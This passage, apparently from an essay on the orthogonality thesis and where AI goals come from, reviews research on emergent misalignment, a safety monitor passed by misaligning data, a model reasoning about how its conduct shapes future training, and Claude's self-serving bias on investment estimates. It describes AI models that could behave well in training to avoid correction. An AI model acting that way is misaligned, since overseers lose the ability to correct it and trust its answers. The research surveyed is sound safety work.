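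Armstrong suggested to Häggström that there may be a position between the orthogonality thesis and the Tall Order. A machine's goal might change as the machine reflects, until it settles. According to the orthogonality thesis, the machine could settle on almost any goal, and according to the Tall Order, it always settles on the same one. If there are a few goals it could settle on, builders cannot choose freely among all goals, but the starting point they give the machine decides which of the few it reaches. Goertzel had imagined something similar in 2005 for human minds that grow much wiser.

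The objection has less force against the 2003 paper than against the 2012 thesis. In 2003 Bostrom used the broad definition throughout, even for the machine that wants only paperclips, so the word does not change its meaning. Müller and Cannon discuss a similar version as a possible repair, in which the machine sees that its goal is wrong but has no motive to change it. They doubt that moral insight without motivation is possible, and point out that the repaired argument would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is then about whether knowing what is right is enough to make an agent do it, which was also the point of disagreement before the thesis had a name.

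### Goals that nobody wrote down

Nearly all the early texts describe machines whose programmers write the goals, or at least the procedure for finding them. Developers today instead make language models by training a large network on text and then adjusting it with examples (fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning. The resulting model tends to behave in certain ways, but no line of its code states its top goal.

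In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with deliberate security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result known as emergent misalignment. According to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post about follow-up experiments, the answers included the opinion that AI should enslave humans, and experts whom the team surveyed before publication had not expected such results. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect under other conditions, including reinforcement learning.

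These experiments bear mainly on the claim about origin. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, described two comparisons. When the team replaced the flawed code with secure code, the misalignment disappeared. It also largely disappeared when the team kept the flawed code but had the requests ask for it and give a reason. The developers' input therefore determined the result, which supports the claim. But they chose examples of code, and the model acquired something closer to an attitude towards people.

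"Fixed by design" still fits this case if it means that the result depends on what the builders put in, whether or not they foresaw it, but it fits badly if it means that designers specify the motivations, as Bostrom wrote in 2003. Yudkowsky came closer in 2001, when he warned that a system that learned by association, or by imitating what it read, could pick up motives nobody had intended. Checking the data may not be enough to prevent this. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found in a stress test that training data can pass a safety monitor and still misalign a small research model.

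The effect can also be small. One reader of *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a post on follow-up experiments, objected that the cleanest tests on an open model, Qwen-2.5, produced only about 4% to 6% misaligned answers. The reader thought the more dramatic figures came partly from test questions that resembled the training data. A model that gives a malicious answer one time in twenty has a bad tendency, which is much weaker than a single supergoal governing everything it does.

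The most relevant finding on persistence comes from the safety lab Apollo Research. While reading transcripts of routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3, Højmark and Newman (2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*) noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect later versions of itself. For example, it sometimes considered that if it misbehaved now, training might make that behaviour more likely in future. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

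Bostrom argued only that machines with a definite top goal would keep it. Nobody wrote a top goal into GLM-5.3, but it sometimes reasons the way his argument describes. In the examples, it seemed to believe it was protecting the goals its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, avoid correction, and pursue its own goals afterwards. The paperclip maximiser in Miller and colleagues' story would have done best with much the same plan.

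Their finding also bears on origin. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model learned to think about what its tests would reward. OpenAI saw elaborate reasoning of this sort in one of its own models by the end of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities. If the guess is right, the developers' methods produced a concern with future training that they had not set out to teach.

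An agent may have reason to preserve its goals and still fail to do so. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and found that training it on about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment. This is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might notice and resist retraining, but it shows that a trained disposition is not always hard to change.

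There is also evidence that care makes a difference, which bears on the danger claim. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise further training for models with ten measurable faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods significantly reduced the faults and left general ability largely intact. This also gives a little support to the possibility claim, though at a level far below superintelligence, because the models' dispositions changed while their abilities stayed about the same.

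Narrow training in good behaviour might also make a model better in general, the reverse of what happened with the insecure code, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Evans. If so, the claim that goals will be harmful without great care is too strong for some methods of training. The summary also describes a subtler failure in a model already on sale. When users asked Anthropic's Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. Anthropic is unlikely to have asked for this bias, and nothing in the answers revealed it to users.
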